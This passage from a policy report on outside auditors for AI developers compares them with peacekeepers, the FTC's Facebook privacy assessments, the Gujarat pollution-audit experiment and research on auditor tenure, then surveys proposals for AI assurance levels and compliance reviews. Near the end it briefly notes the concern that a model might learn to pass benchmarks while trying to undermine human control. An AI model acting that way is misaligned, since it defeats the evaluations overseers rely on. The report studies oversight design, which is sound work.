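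| What could it see? | Fighters at the assembly points | Enough to warn of hidden weapons | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see |
| What could it publish? | Less important, because it could respond itself | Reports to the Security Council | Its assessments, after limited redactions |
| Who could end the arrangement? | Britain, which had agreed to stay until a new government took office | The Security Council | Presumably Anthropic |
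| What followed from a bad finding? | A credible threat of force | Very little | Publicity |

METR meets part of Walter's first condition, because it has a reputation to protect and exists to study dangerous AI. It has no power to punish Anthropic, so it does not meet the second. Illinois will add fines from 2028, but they are small and the auditor will not impose them.

A monitor can still be useful if someone who reads its reports can act on them. States that sign a ceasefire keep their armies, so each can respond when an observer reports a violation, but rebels who have disarmed cannot, which is why Walter thought they needed a guarantor. Governments still have more power than AI developers because they can pass laws, and customers can switch to a competitor. An auditor's warning is much less useful if it comes after a company has become too important for a government to confront.

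Even a government that can act may choose not to. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington seldom confronts other countries about violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The think tank is highly sceptical of arms control, but the motive it describes is plausible. METR's investigators at OpenAI admitted to a similar worry.

Another important difference is why the third party is invited. In Zimbabwe, each side accepted the guarantor partly because it feared the other, but an AI developer usually invites an auditor to reassure people who had no part in the choice. Peacekeepers tended to go where peace was hardest to keep, whereas careful companies are probably the most willing to invite auditors, so audited companies might turn out to be safer than others even if the audits achieved nothing.

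In Zimbabwe, Britain's reputation for favouring white Rhodesians reassured a minority that was about to give up power. This does not support using an auditor with close ties to an AI developer. Such an auditor reassures the developer, but the public is the side that needs to be convinced.

The public is also not a signatory to the auditor's contract. The Patriotic Front could refuse to sign until Britain sent troops, and the RPF could negotiate for a share of the army. Nobody negotiates that contract on behalf of the people an AI model might harm, and those people have nothing they can withhold until the terms improve. A legislature could withhold something for them, for example by making permission to release a model depend on the auditor's access.

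Britain tied its soldiers' departure to the arrival of a new government, whereas OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce run for fixed terms of four months and six weeks, respectively. A fixed term is acceptable for a single investigation, but it gives little support to a promise that has no end date. An AI developer's transition also has no obvious end.

Walter's theory may fit the relationship between competing developers better than the one between a developer and the public. A developer that slows down alone makes itself vulnerable, much like an army that disarms first. Anthropic gave this reason when it dropped its implied promise to pause on its own. Developers might all prefer to slow down if each could be sure the others would too. An auditor with access to all of them could report whether they had slowed down, and METR's joint assessment of four companies shows such access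 is possible. But METR could not stop a company from racing ahead, and any of the four could have left the assessment without the others' consent.

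## Outside privacy assessments of Facebook under federal orders

An AI company can choose whether to invite an assessor back after a six-week visit. Facebook has had no such choice since 2012, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, required regular outside assessments of its privacy practices for 20 years. The assessors reported on schedule, but their public reports contained no warning of the company's best-known privacy scandal.

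### What Facebook agreed to

The FTC had accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. According to the FTC's later *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, Facebook settled by agreeing not to misrepresent how private users' information was, to get users' express consent before sharing information more widely than their settings allowed, and to run a comprehensive privacy programme.

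Facebook had to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme within 180 days and another every two years for the next 20 years, according to *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), subject to the FTC's approval. Gray (2018) points out in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* that Facebook had to send the FTC later assessments only if the agency asked for them.

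The standard was loose in two ways. The programme had to be "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks. Gray, who once worked at the FTC, distinguishes this from a duty to protect privacy reasonably. The assessor also had to use procedures generally accepted in its profession, but accountants accept several kinds, some much less demanding than others.

Officials described stricter checks. In its announcement, the FTC (2012) called them "biennial privacy audits". David Vladeck, who ran its consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure that Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, were keeping the commitments in their privacy policies. Another official said an audit might take six months.

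### Checking a statement or testing the company

PwC's task was narrower. In its *Report of Independent Accountants* (2015), PwC explained that it had examined "Management's Assertion" that Facebook had a privacy programme with working controls, based on "Company-specific criteria". So Facebook's managers listed their controls and stated that the controls worked, and PwC gave an opinion on that statement.

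Accountants call this an attestation. Gray notes that it is technically a type of audit, though critics often say it is an assessment and not an audit. Gray adds that a detailed enough attestation would look much like a more thorough audit. Who decides what to check and how hard the assessor tests it matter more than the label.

One of the listed controls might be a procedure for reviewing outside apps that ask for users' data. An assessor could read the procedure, confirm that employees know about it and look at a few completed reviews. A more thorough auditor would submit an app that asked for too much data and see whether anyone stopped it. That auditor might also ask where the data goes after an app collects it, even if nothing on management's list covers the question. Gray quotes a security specialist who compared the weaker approach to a high jump in which the company designs its own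 bar and the certifier confirms that the company cleared it.

Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy professor, warned in 2016 that policymakers mistakenly thought these assessments were as rigorous as formal audits, which let the FTC and the companies present them as effective. Google's reports, which PwC also wrote, were especially thin. According to Gray, they covered seven points, such as whether Google had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. Google had dozens of products, but the redacted version of its first report was 22 pages long.

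PwC did some testing at Facebook. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the first assessment covered samples of Facebook's data as well as its written policies, and PwC referred to "test procedures" in its 2017 report. Gray replies that auditors can use the word "test" for as little as asking employees whether a control exists. She had only heavily redacted copies, so PwC may have done more than she could see. There is less doubt that Facebook set the criteria. Another IAPP article says that PwC appeared to concede to The New York Times that such an assessment measures a company against its own standard.

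### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 an app called thisisyourdigitallife collected information about Facebook users, which Facebook's rules then allowed. The app's developer broke those rules by selling the information to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook discovered the sale in late 2015, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). EPIC (2018) puts the number of people affected at 87 million.

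PwC's next report covered the two years to February 11, 2017, and Facebook learned of the sale in the middle of that period. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. It added that this opinion was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", as quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. The collection took place in the previous reporting period, for which PwC had examined a similar assertion.

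Neither company fully explained the gap. PwC declined to comment, and Facebook said it remained strongly committed to protecting people's information. AP's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) said the redacted report left unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica, and 9to5Mac added that it was also unclear whether Facebook was required to. EPIC's president, Marc Rotenberg, called the clean report "extraordinary".

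If Facebook did not tell PwC about the incident, PwC was relying on its client to disclose problems. If Facebook did tell PwC, the firm may have decided that the incident did not contradict the assertion, because the app had obtained the data through a channel that Facebook permitted at the time. In that case, PwC's opinion could have been correct about the assertion but of very little use to users who wanted to know whether their information was safe.

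Gray argues that the FTC's privacy cases usually arise from problems a company has overlooked or failed to disclose properly, and that managers are unlikely to list controls for problems they have overlooked. It also appeared from the redacted copies that nobody had mapped where users' information went. But some people inside Facebook saw the danger. Gray cites a former employee who told The Guardian that he had tried in 2011 and 2012 to get senior executives to audit outside developers. An assessor who asked staff what worried them, instead of starting from management's list, might have heard about the problem years before the scandal.

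A clean assessment can also make enforcement harder. In an earlier case against LifeLock, FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. But in its 2019 complaint against Facebook, the FTC alleged that the company had failed to maintain a privacy programme reasonably designed to address privacy risks. PwC had cleared that programme. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had misrepresented how much control users had over their information and what the company shared with outsiders. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

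The 2012 order therefore required Facebook to keep an assessor but did not make the assessments thorough, and the assessor probably did little to make detecting a breach more likely. Illinois could repeat this mistake with AI developers, because its auditors must also follow generally accepted standards and might confirm every control on a developer's list without checking whether the list was complete.

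### The 2019 settlement

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, the largest fine ever imposed for a privacy violation, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Denies Meta Bid to Force FTC Into Court Over Privacy Deal* (2023). A year earlier, Gray had warned that people tended to overestimate the penalties for breaking federal privacy orders, which was too pessimistic in this case.

Two of the five commissioners dissented. The majority argued that the settlement far exceeded what the FTC could expect to win after years of litigation (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019, *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons*). But the FTC also gave up any claim that Facebook, its officers or its directors had violated the 2012 order. Commissioner Rohit Chopra criticised this release in his dissent (Ad Law Access, 2019).

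The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) put the new terms into effect in April 2020, after a federal judge approved them.

| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Facebook, with the FTC's approval | Facebook, with the approval of a board committee and the FTC |
| Who pays? | Facebook | Facebook |
| What may the assessor see? | Unclear, because its contract with Facebook was private | All relevant material, unless Facebook has a reasonable claim of legal privilege |
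| What may it publish? | The FTC released redacted copies | The order gives the assessor no right to publish; the FTC receives every assessment |
| Who can end the arrangement? | Facebook could change assessors but had to have one | Facebook needs a majority of the board committee to remove an assessor, and still has to have one |
| What follows from a bad finding? | The FTC could investigate and seek penalties | The same, and managers must show the committee how they will fix the problems |

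The rules on evidence address the criticism of PwC's work. The assessor may not rely primarily on management's statements for any finding. It must look for gaps and weaknesses, list the documents, tests and interviews it used, and explain why they are enough to justify its conclusions. Facebook must disclose all material facts. If the FTC asks for the assessor's documents, the assessor has ten days to hand them over and cannot withhold any as confidential.

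Facebook must also notify both the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming that an outside company has obtained or used the information of at least 500 people in breach of Facebook's rules. These terms would have required Facebook to tell its assessor about a sale of data like the one to Cambridge Analytica.

The FTC's power over the assessor is a little weaker than its chairman suggested. Simons (2019) told reporters that the agency could "approve and fire" the assessor. Facebook must submit the assessor's name for approval before each assessment, so the FTC can refuse to accept the same firm again. But the order does not expressly let the FTC dismiss an assessor partway through. The Justice Department has the same right of approval.

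Facebook cannot easily dismiss an assessor either. A majority of a new privacy committee of independent directors must agree, and the FTC must approve the replacement. The committee meets with the assessor every quarter, for part of the time without management present. Shareholders can remove a committee member for good-faith work on the committee only with two-thirds of the votes. The White House accord on AI also relies on independent board committees, but no regulator approves the auditor. Facebook's committee could still dismiss a critical assessor, and the order does not require it to give a reason or tell the public.

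Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and every year that the company complies with the order as a whole. They face civil and criminal penalties for false certifications, but they may rely on their own knowledge, statements from knowledgeable staff and certain internal reports. An executive who hasn't been told about a problem could therefore sign a false certification in good faith, so the certifications depend on someone finding the problem first.

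The order runs for 20 years, to April 2040. If the government files a complaint in federal court alleging another violation, the 20 years start again, unless the court dismisses the complaint or finds no violation.

### A critical report and a slow response

Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, chose the consulting firm Protiviti as its new assessor. Protiviti's first report covered the six months to April 2021 and reached the FTC that July. Protiviti found that the main foundations of an effective programme were in place, but that the gaps and weaknesses required "substantial additional work" and more investment. The FTC redacted most of the details, but its description of the individual problems takes up about a thousand numbered paragraphs of a supporting document.

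This report was far more critical than PwC's, which suggests that the stricter rules helped. Other factors may also have contributed. Protiviti was a different firm examining a new and more ambitious programme, and it knew how PwC's clean opinion had looked after the scandal.

The FTC took 22 months to act publicly on the report. In May 2023 it said it had reason to believe that Meta had failed to establish an effective privacy programme. It also accused Meta of misrepresenting how long apps could keep receiving information about people who had stopped using them, and of letting children on its Messenger Kids app talk to contacts their parents had not approved. Meta called the allegations "without merit" and said it would keep investing in privacy.

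The FTC proposed to bar Meta from making money from data about users under 18. It also proposed to bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied fully with the order and had no material gaps or weaknesses. Besides monitoring Meta, the assessor would have been able to hold up its product launches by refusing to sign.

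An AI auditor with such a power could make a promise to delay a dangerous model much more believable. But the proposal would also have given Meta a strong reason to pressure an assessor that it pays. The test was also severe, because a careful assessor will find some weaknesses at almost any large company. Meta might have waited a very long time to release anything if the assessor interpreted "material" strictly, while a loose interpretation would have made the confirmation mean little.

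None of this has come into force, because Meta has challenged the FTC's right to change the order. Meta (2024) argued that it agreed to the order but never agreed that the FTC could modify it. Judge Timothy Kelly ruled in November 2023 that he had no jurisdiction. Meta also raised constitutional objections, but in March 2024 an appeals court found that none was likely to succeed and refused to pause the FTC's proceeding, according to Mehrotra (2024). In January 2025 the FTC rejected Meta's arguments about the agency's authority (*Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, 2025).

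Four months later the appeals court sided with Meta on jurisdiction. *United States v. Facebook, Inc* (Randolph, 2025) held that the detailed privacy terms were part of the order Kelly had approved, so Kelly had to consider Meta's claims. The appeals court did not decide whether the FTC could change the terms. The government maintains that Meta settled knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders, subject to later court review (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). At a hearing on November 12, 2026, Meta's lawyer argued that Kelly's court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Mathur-Ashton, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, 2026). By early December Kelly had apparently not ruled.

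Protiviti delivered its findings more than five years ago, and the courts have not yet settled who may tighten the order in response. Meta must still follow the existing terms and may have since fixed many of the problems. Under the order's timetable, assessors should have completed two more assessments by the summer of 2025, but nobody is required to publish them. A delay this long would be even more damaging in AI, where a company may replace its models, safeguards and safety framework several times before a court rules.

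State attorneys general obtained different terms in August 2026, when Meta settled a lawsuit over harm to children. Meta and a committee of states will choose the auditor together, and the auditor will issue public summaries and review Meta's plans for correcting material failures, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026). The auditor will also have "expansive access to information and resources" and may speak to the attorneys general, as quoted in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). These terms give regulators more say in choosing the auditor and let the public see more of its findings. But the states would still have to act on a bad report, and Meta has spent more than three years resisting the FTC's attempt to act on one.

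## Auditors paid by the firms they inspect

PwC's clean reports on Facebook could have come from leniency, a narrow assignment or missing information. Outsiders could not tell which because nobody had independently tested the same controls. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories also chose and paid the auditors who inspected their pollution, but a second inspector could repeat the readings a few days later. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) used such repeat readings to learn how often auditors lied and whether better terms would make them more honest.

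### Audits that cost less than the tests

In 1995, farmers sued Gujarat's government for letting industry dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to have an outside audit every year. An auditor had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the plant's air emissions and wastewater, and report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

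The rules were strict on paper. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. A plant that skipped its audit could lose its water and electricity.

Hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Auditors who charged so little were presumably not taking all the readings. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement, and industry asked the court to scrap the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

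### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator in the areas around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They listed 633 plants that seemed to need an audit and randomly picked half of them for new terms. They then dropped the plants that turned out to be exempt, using the same criteria for both groups. This left 233 plants on the new terms and 240 on the ordinary ones, most of them textile factories. Because the plants were assigned at random, any later difference between the groups probably came from the terms.

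The new terms had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the sampling and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The colleges weren't allowed to audit plants of this class themselves, so they had no business to win from them.
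- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

| | Ordinary audits | Audits on the new terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central pool |
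| What could the auditor see? | The plant, on three visits arranged in advance | The same |
| What could it publish? | A report to the plant and the regulator | The same |
| Who could end the arrangement? | The plant, by hiring someone else | Not the plant |
| What followed from a bad finding? | Possible fines or closure, though the regulator barely used the reports | The same penalties, but with more reliable reports |

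Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants audited on ordinary terms, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with a second inspector's findings in both groups.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest sign of false reporting was in the readings for particulate matter, the small particles that plants release from their boilers. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants under the ordinary audit terms, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit.

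Such bunching is suspicious, but it has innocent explanations. Cleaning up costs money, so plants might do just enough to pass. The regulator might also have set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet. In either case, a second inspector would find the same cluster of readings just below the limit.

Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that narrow band just under the limit. The colleges found 59% of readings over the limit, while the auditors had reported 7%. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors had apparently made some plants look dirtier than they were, probably because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

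Across all pollutants, the colleges found about 56% of readings within the limits, while auditors on ordinary terms reported nearly 85%. The new terms shrank that gap from 29 percentage points to about five. Some false reporting continued. For particulate matter, 39% of readings by auditors on the new terms fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant on the new terms than at a plant that had hired it. Firms therefore lied less often when the plant had no say in hiring them, and the improvement did not depend on more honest firms volunteering for the experiment.

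The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, pollution at plants on the new terms was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants on ordinary terms account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

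The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Those plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of its actions against plants just above it. Honest reports changed behaviour where a plant expected a serious penalty. An AI developer facing one of Illinois's small fines is more like a plant just above the limit.

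### Which part of the reform worked

Each plant on the new terms got all four parts of the package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Testing every combination would have required up to 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few plants per group for clear results.

Reported pollution at plants on the new terms fell during the first year, presumably because plants were cleaning up, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as pay for accuracy began. That suggests the pay made auditors more honest, but something else might have changed at the same time. At plants on ordinary terms, auditors also seemed to report more accurately when the colleges had recently rechecked one of the auditors' clients.

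Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could accept a higher fee and still not take the readings. Repeat checks would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would keep attracting clients. A randomly assigned auditor might skip the tests if the fee didn't cover them. This reasoning is sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

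Gujarat then adopted only some parts of the reform. The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012, but they also needed the court's permission, so random assignment and fixed fees weren't introduced across the state until 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so officials have no say either. But as of 2019 the regulator had not introduced repeat measurements at the plants, and its officials reviewed the audit reports instead. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted only the practicable suggestions. If Duflo and colleagues are right about how the parts work together, Gujarat left out the one that makes it hard for a plant to bribe its assigned auditor.

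India's national rules are also a compromise. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment, but it also lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company responsible for the site) among an auditor's tasks, and it leaves fees to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) explains that companies may hire auditors to check their own compliance, and reports experts' view that the scheme's integrity will depend on how independent the auditors are. An auditor who can be a company's paid adviser one year and its randomly assigned inspector the next has a reason to inspect it leniently. The rules forbid auditors to have had a financial interest in the company, which may prevent some of these conflicts.

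Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the experiment's reforms cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, mainly from cleaner air and water. But they followed the plants for only two years, and they warn that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### Who pays for factory audits, and who comes back

Many clothing, toy and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. In 2012, a few weeks after auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as safe, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits.

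Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The audits recorded an average of 6.5 violations each. The study compared audits of the same factory with each other, so that consistently bad factories would not distort the results. It also adjusted for the number of earlier audits, because factories tend to fix problems over successive audits.

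Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did. This effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, although the two studies measured different things. One possible reason is that the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had less control than a plant in Gujarat. Payment by the inspected firm may do less harm when the firm can't also choose among auditors.

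Teams recorded 4% fewer violations when at least one auditor had visited the factory before. Among audits by teams of two or more, or when each factory's first audit is excluded, this difference shrinks to about 3% and could easily be due to chance. The effect of who paid remains in both cases.

Audit teams with more training and general experience found more violations. Each extra course in auditing skills taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with about 2% more violations found. A team whose longest-serving member had been with the auditing company for two years would find about 6.1 violations, compared with 6.7 if that member had been there for six years, after which the gains levelled off. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference.

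Nobody inspected these factories a second time to establish the true number of violations. Returning auditors might have found fewer because they were too friendly with the managers, looked in the same places as before, or sensibly ignored trivial faults. The study was observational, but the auditing company assigned its staff mainly by language and availability, which makes a hidden bias less likely.

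Restaurant inspections in Florida suggest that inspectors can become less thorough on return visits even when they haven't grown friendly with the business. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that a new inspector reports 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit. Jin and Lee ruled out that restaurants had won inspectors over, and concluded that inspectors probably pay closer attention the first time they see a kitchen.

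### Long tenure in financial auditing

Accountants have argued for decades about whether companies should have to change auditors. American law requires an audit firm to replace the partner in charge of a client at least every five years, but the client can keep the same firm (Lennox 2014, *Auditor tenure and rotation*). The European Union goes further by making companies seek offers from other firms after ten years.

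Zvi Singer and Jing Zhang found that keeping the same audit firm for a long time harmed audits in the United States, and that changing the audit partner did not fully solve the problem, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2018). Their study supports the common suspicion that auditors become lenient with long-term clients.

More recent work casts doubt on much of the evidence for that suspicion. Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024) point out in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* that earlier studies tended to compare clients that had kept their auditors for a long time with clients that had not, and that these groups differ from the start. For example, an orderly company might both keep its auditor and produce accurate accounts, and a study would then credit the long relationship for accuracy that was there in the first year. When Zhou and colleagues followed the same auditor and client over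 time, they found no evidence that audit quality rose or fell.

For *Audit firm tenure, non-audit services and internal assessments of audit quality*, Bell, Causholli and Knechel used a large accounting firm's internal reviews of its audits. The reviews covered 265 American audits and scored 55 activities in each, according to IFAC, the international accountants' federation. Audits in the first year with a client scored worse, and quality improved soon afterwards. It declined again when the relationship became very long, but only for private companies. Among companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, a high-quality audit was most likely after a very long relationship. The evidence comes from a single firm judging its own work, but it is unusually direct, because the reviewers examined the audits themselves instead of inferring their quality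 from the clients' accounts.

Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of the audit market. In the model, auditors who stay longer can do better work at lower cost and clients misstate their accounts less often, but forced rotation disrupts these gains. Jackson, Moldrich and Roebuck (2008), in *Mandatory audit firm rotation and audit quality*, found little or no benefit from forcing companies to switch audit firms once they counted the cost of switching.

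Replacing only the audit partner seems to have little effect on audit quality, good or bad. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used American data from 2008 to 2014 and found no decline in quality during a partner's term and little sign that a new partner noticed more problems. New partners did need more hours, and some audit firms prepared for the change by having the next partner shadow the current one.

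A lighter remedy is to tell the public how long the auditor has worked for the firm. *Audit regulation and auditors' behaviour* (2025) found some evidence that audits improved after American auditors had to disclose this. Auditors seemed to respond whether they had served a client for a short or long time, perhaps because they expected more scrutiny.

On balance, the evidence from financial auditing gives more reason to worry about an auditor's first year with a client than its tenth. Singer and Zhang's result is a reason for caution, but the studies that follow the same pairs of auditor and client over time, or examine the audits directly, are more convincing.

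### Knowledge and deference over several years

DeAngelo's definition of audit quality has two parts, discovering a breach and reporting it. Over the years, an auditor may become more likely to discover a breach as they learn more about the firm, but less likely to report it as they become more deferential. The invented numbers below show how these two changes might combine for someone checking an AI developer's promises.

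| Year | Chance of discovering a breach | Chance of reporting it if discovered | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| 3 | 70% | 85% | 60% |
| 8 | 75% | 60% | 45% |

Here the auditor has become noticeably deferential by year eight but still catches more than a newcomer would. Replacing it would weaken detection at first but improve it by the replacement's third year. Rotation can therefore make sense for a ten-year promise, but a developer that could choose the date would benefit most from bringing in a newcomer just before it was most tempted to break the promise.

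How fast an auditor learns depends on what it inspects. A factory auditor with a checklist can find a blocked exit on the first day, so familiarity adds little. An AI developer is more like a large company with complicated accounts, which takes time to learn. METR's teams at Anthropic and OpenAI both had to correct early misunderstandings as they saw more evidence. Sending such auditors away after a few weeks wastes much of what they have learned.

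Deference may also grow faster in AI than in accounting, because AI evaluators face much less pressure from lawsuits and regulators' inspections. So the finding that long tenure does no harm to the audits of public companies may depend on safeguards that AI evaluators lack. The case for letting an evaluator stay two or three years seems strong, but the case for a longer stay depends on whether anyone is checking the evaluator.

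### When nobody can repeat the reading

The colleges in Gujarat could catch a false report because the pollution in a plant's waste water can be measured and compared with a legal limit. Some AI safety commitments are almost as easy to recheck. If a developer promises that two employees will approve every request for access to its model weights, a second reviewer could count the approvals in a random sample of the same requests. The reviewer would still depend on the developer's records, which could be falsified, but a plant could also cheat by running its cleaning equipment only on the day of the audit.

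Other claims rest on judgment. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Two honest teams could reach estimates at opposite ends of that range, and a third team could not resolve the disagreement by measurement. Paying evaluators for accuracy would then reward them for guessing what the team repeating their check was likely to conclude. Repeat checks could still show whether an evaluator had read the documents it cited or omitted contrary evidence.

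Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked for fewer than 500 plants, and more firms wanted to take part than the researchers could use. Only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer in depth. A lottery among three or four of them would prevent a developer from picking the most lenient, but many of their staff would still know each other.

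A common pool like the one Anthropic has proposed would help METR less than a firm that depends on its clients' fees, because METR needs access from developers rather than money. In Gujarat, random assignment also gave auditors access, because each plant had to admit the auditor it was assigned.

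## Proposals for keeping an auditor independent and in place

Factories in Gujarat had to admit whichever auditor the researchers assigned, but AI evaluators have no such right of entry. Most proposals to strengthen evaluators' position focus on what they should see and publish once a developer has let them in. Fewer address who appoints them, and hardly any address how their engagements end.

### Levels of assurance

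Brundage and colleagues offer the broadest proposal, which sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can assess | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
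| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with enough evidence to rule out any serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor needs more access at higher levels. That access can include a model's internals, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and staff interviews. How long the auditor must stay depends on the subject. Brundage and colleagues want periodic deep reviews of slow-changing subjects such as safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of settings that change constantly. For a promise to protect model weights,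 that could mean a yearly review of the approval rules, another review whenever the weights move to a new cluster, and an automatic alert when someone changes the permissions.

METR's access at Anthropic since October probably comes close to AAL-2 on the questions METR studies, but a company can host an AAL-2 audit one year and decline it the next. To help address this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They also want governments to include audit requirements when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. This requirement may do the most to keep an auditor in place, because a developer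 that dropped its auditor could lose sales.

All this would take new institutions and a lot of money. Cotra's more basic objection is that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and training may simply teach models to do well on the benchmarks. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, similarly says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations become less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of agents.

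This is a strong objection to giving a high assurance level to the claim that a model is safe. It is much weaker when the question is whether a company ran a test it had promised.

### Compliance reviews

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published in 2025 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, concentrates on that narrower question. A company planning a review has to settle six points:

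1. Who conducts the review?
2. What sources of information may the reviewer consider?
3. How does the reviewer assess compliance?
4. What does the outside world learn about the review?
5. How do the findings guide development and deployment?
6. When do reviews take place?

For each question the paper suggests a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" approach, so a company could be comprehensive on one question and minimalist on another. For example, it might let a reviewer sample every access log and interview the engineers who guard its model weights, then publish a single line confirming that the review took place. Outsiders would learn very little from that. They might learn more from a limited review published in full, because they could see its limits.

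A company could commit not to release a model until it had fixed the breaches its reviewer found, so that a bad finding would have a real consequence. The company would still have to carry out this commitment itself, but a reviewer could check next time whether it had.

The paper lists security risk, extra cost and reputational damage among the drawbacks, and argues that practices from other industries can reduce them. But a review is useful partly because the company fears reputational damage. None of the six questions covers the reviewer's payment or dismissal, so a company could have good answers to all six and still be free to replace its reviewer after a bad year.

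### What the evaluators want

Evaluators have published terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) came out on September 18, six days after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outsiders. More than 200 researchers have signed this public letter, according to Reuters, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It sets five conditions:

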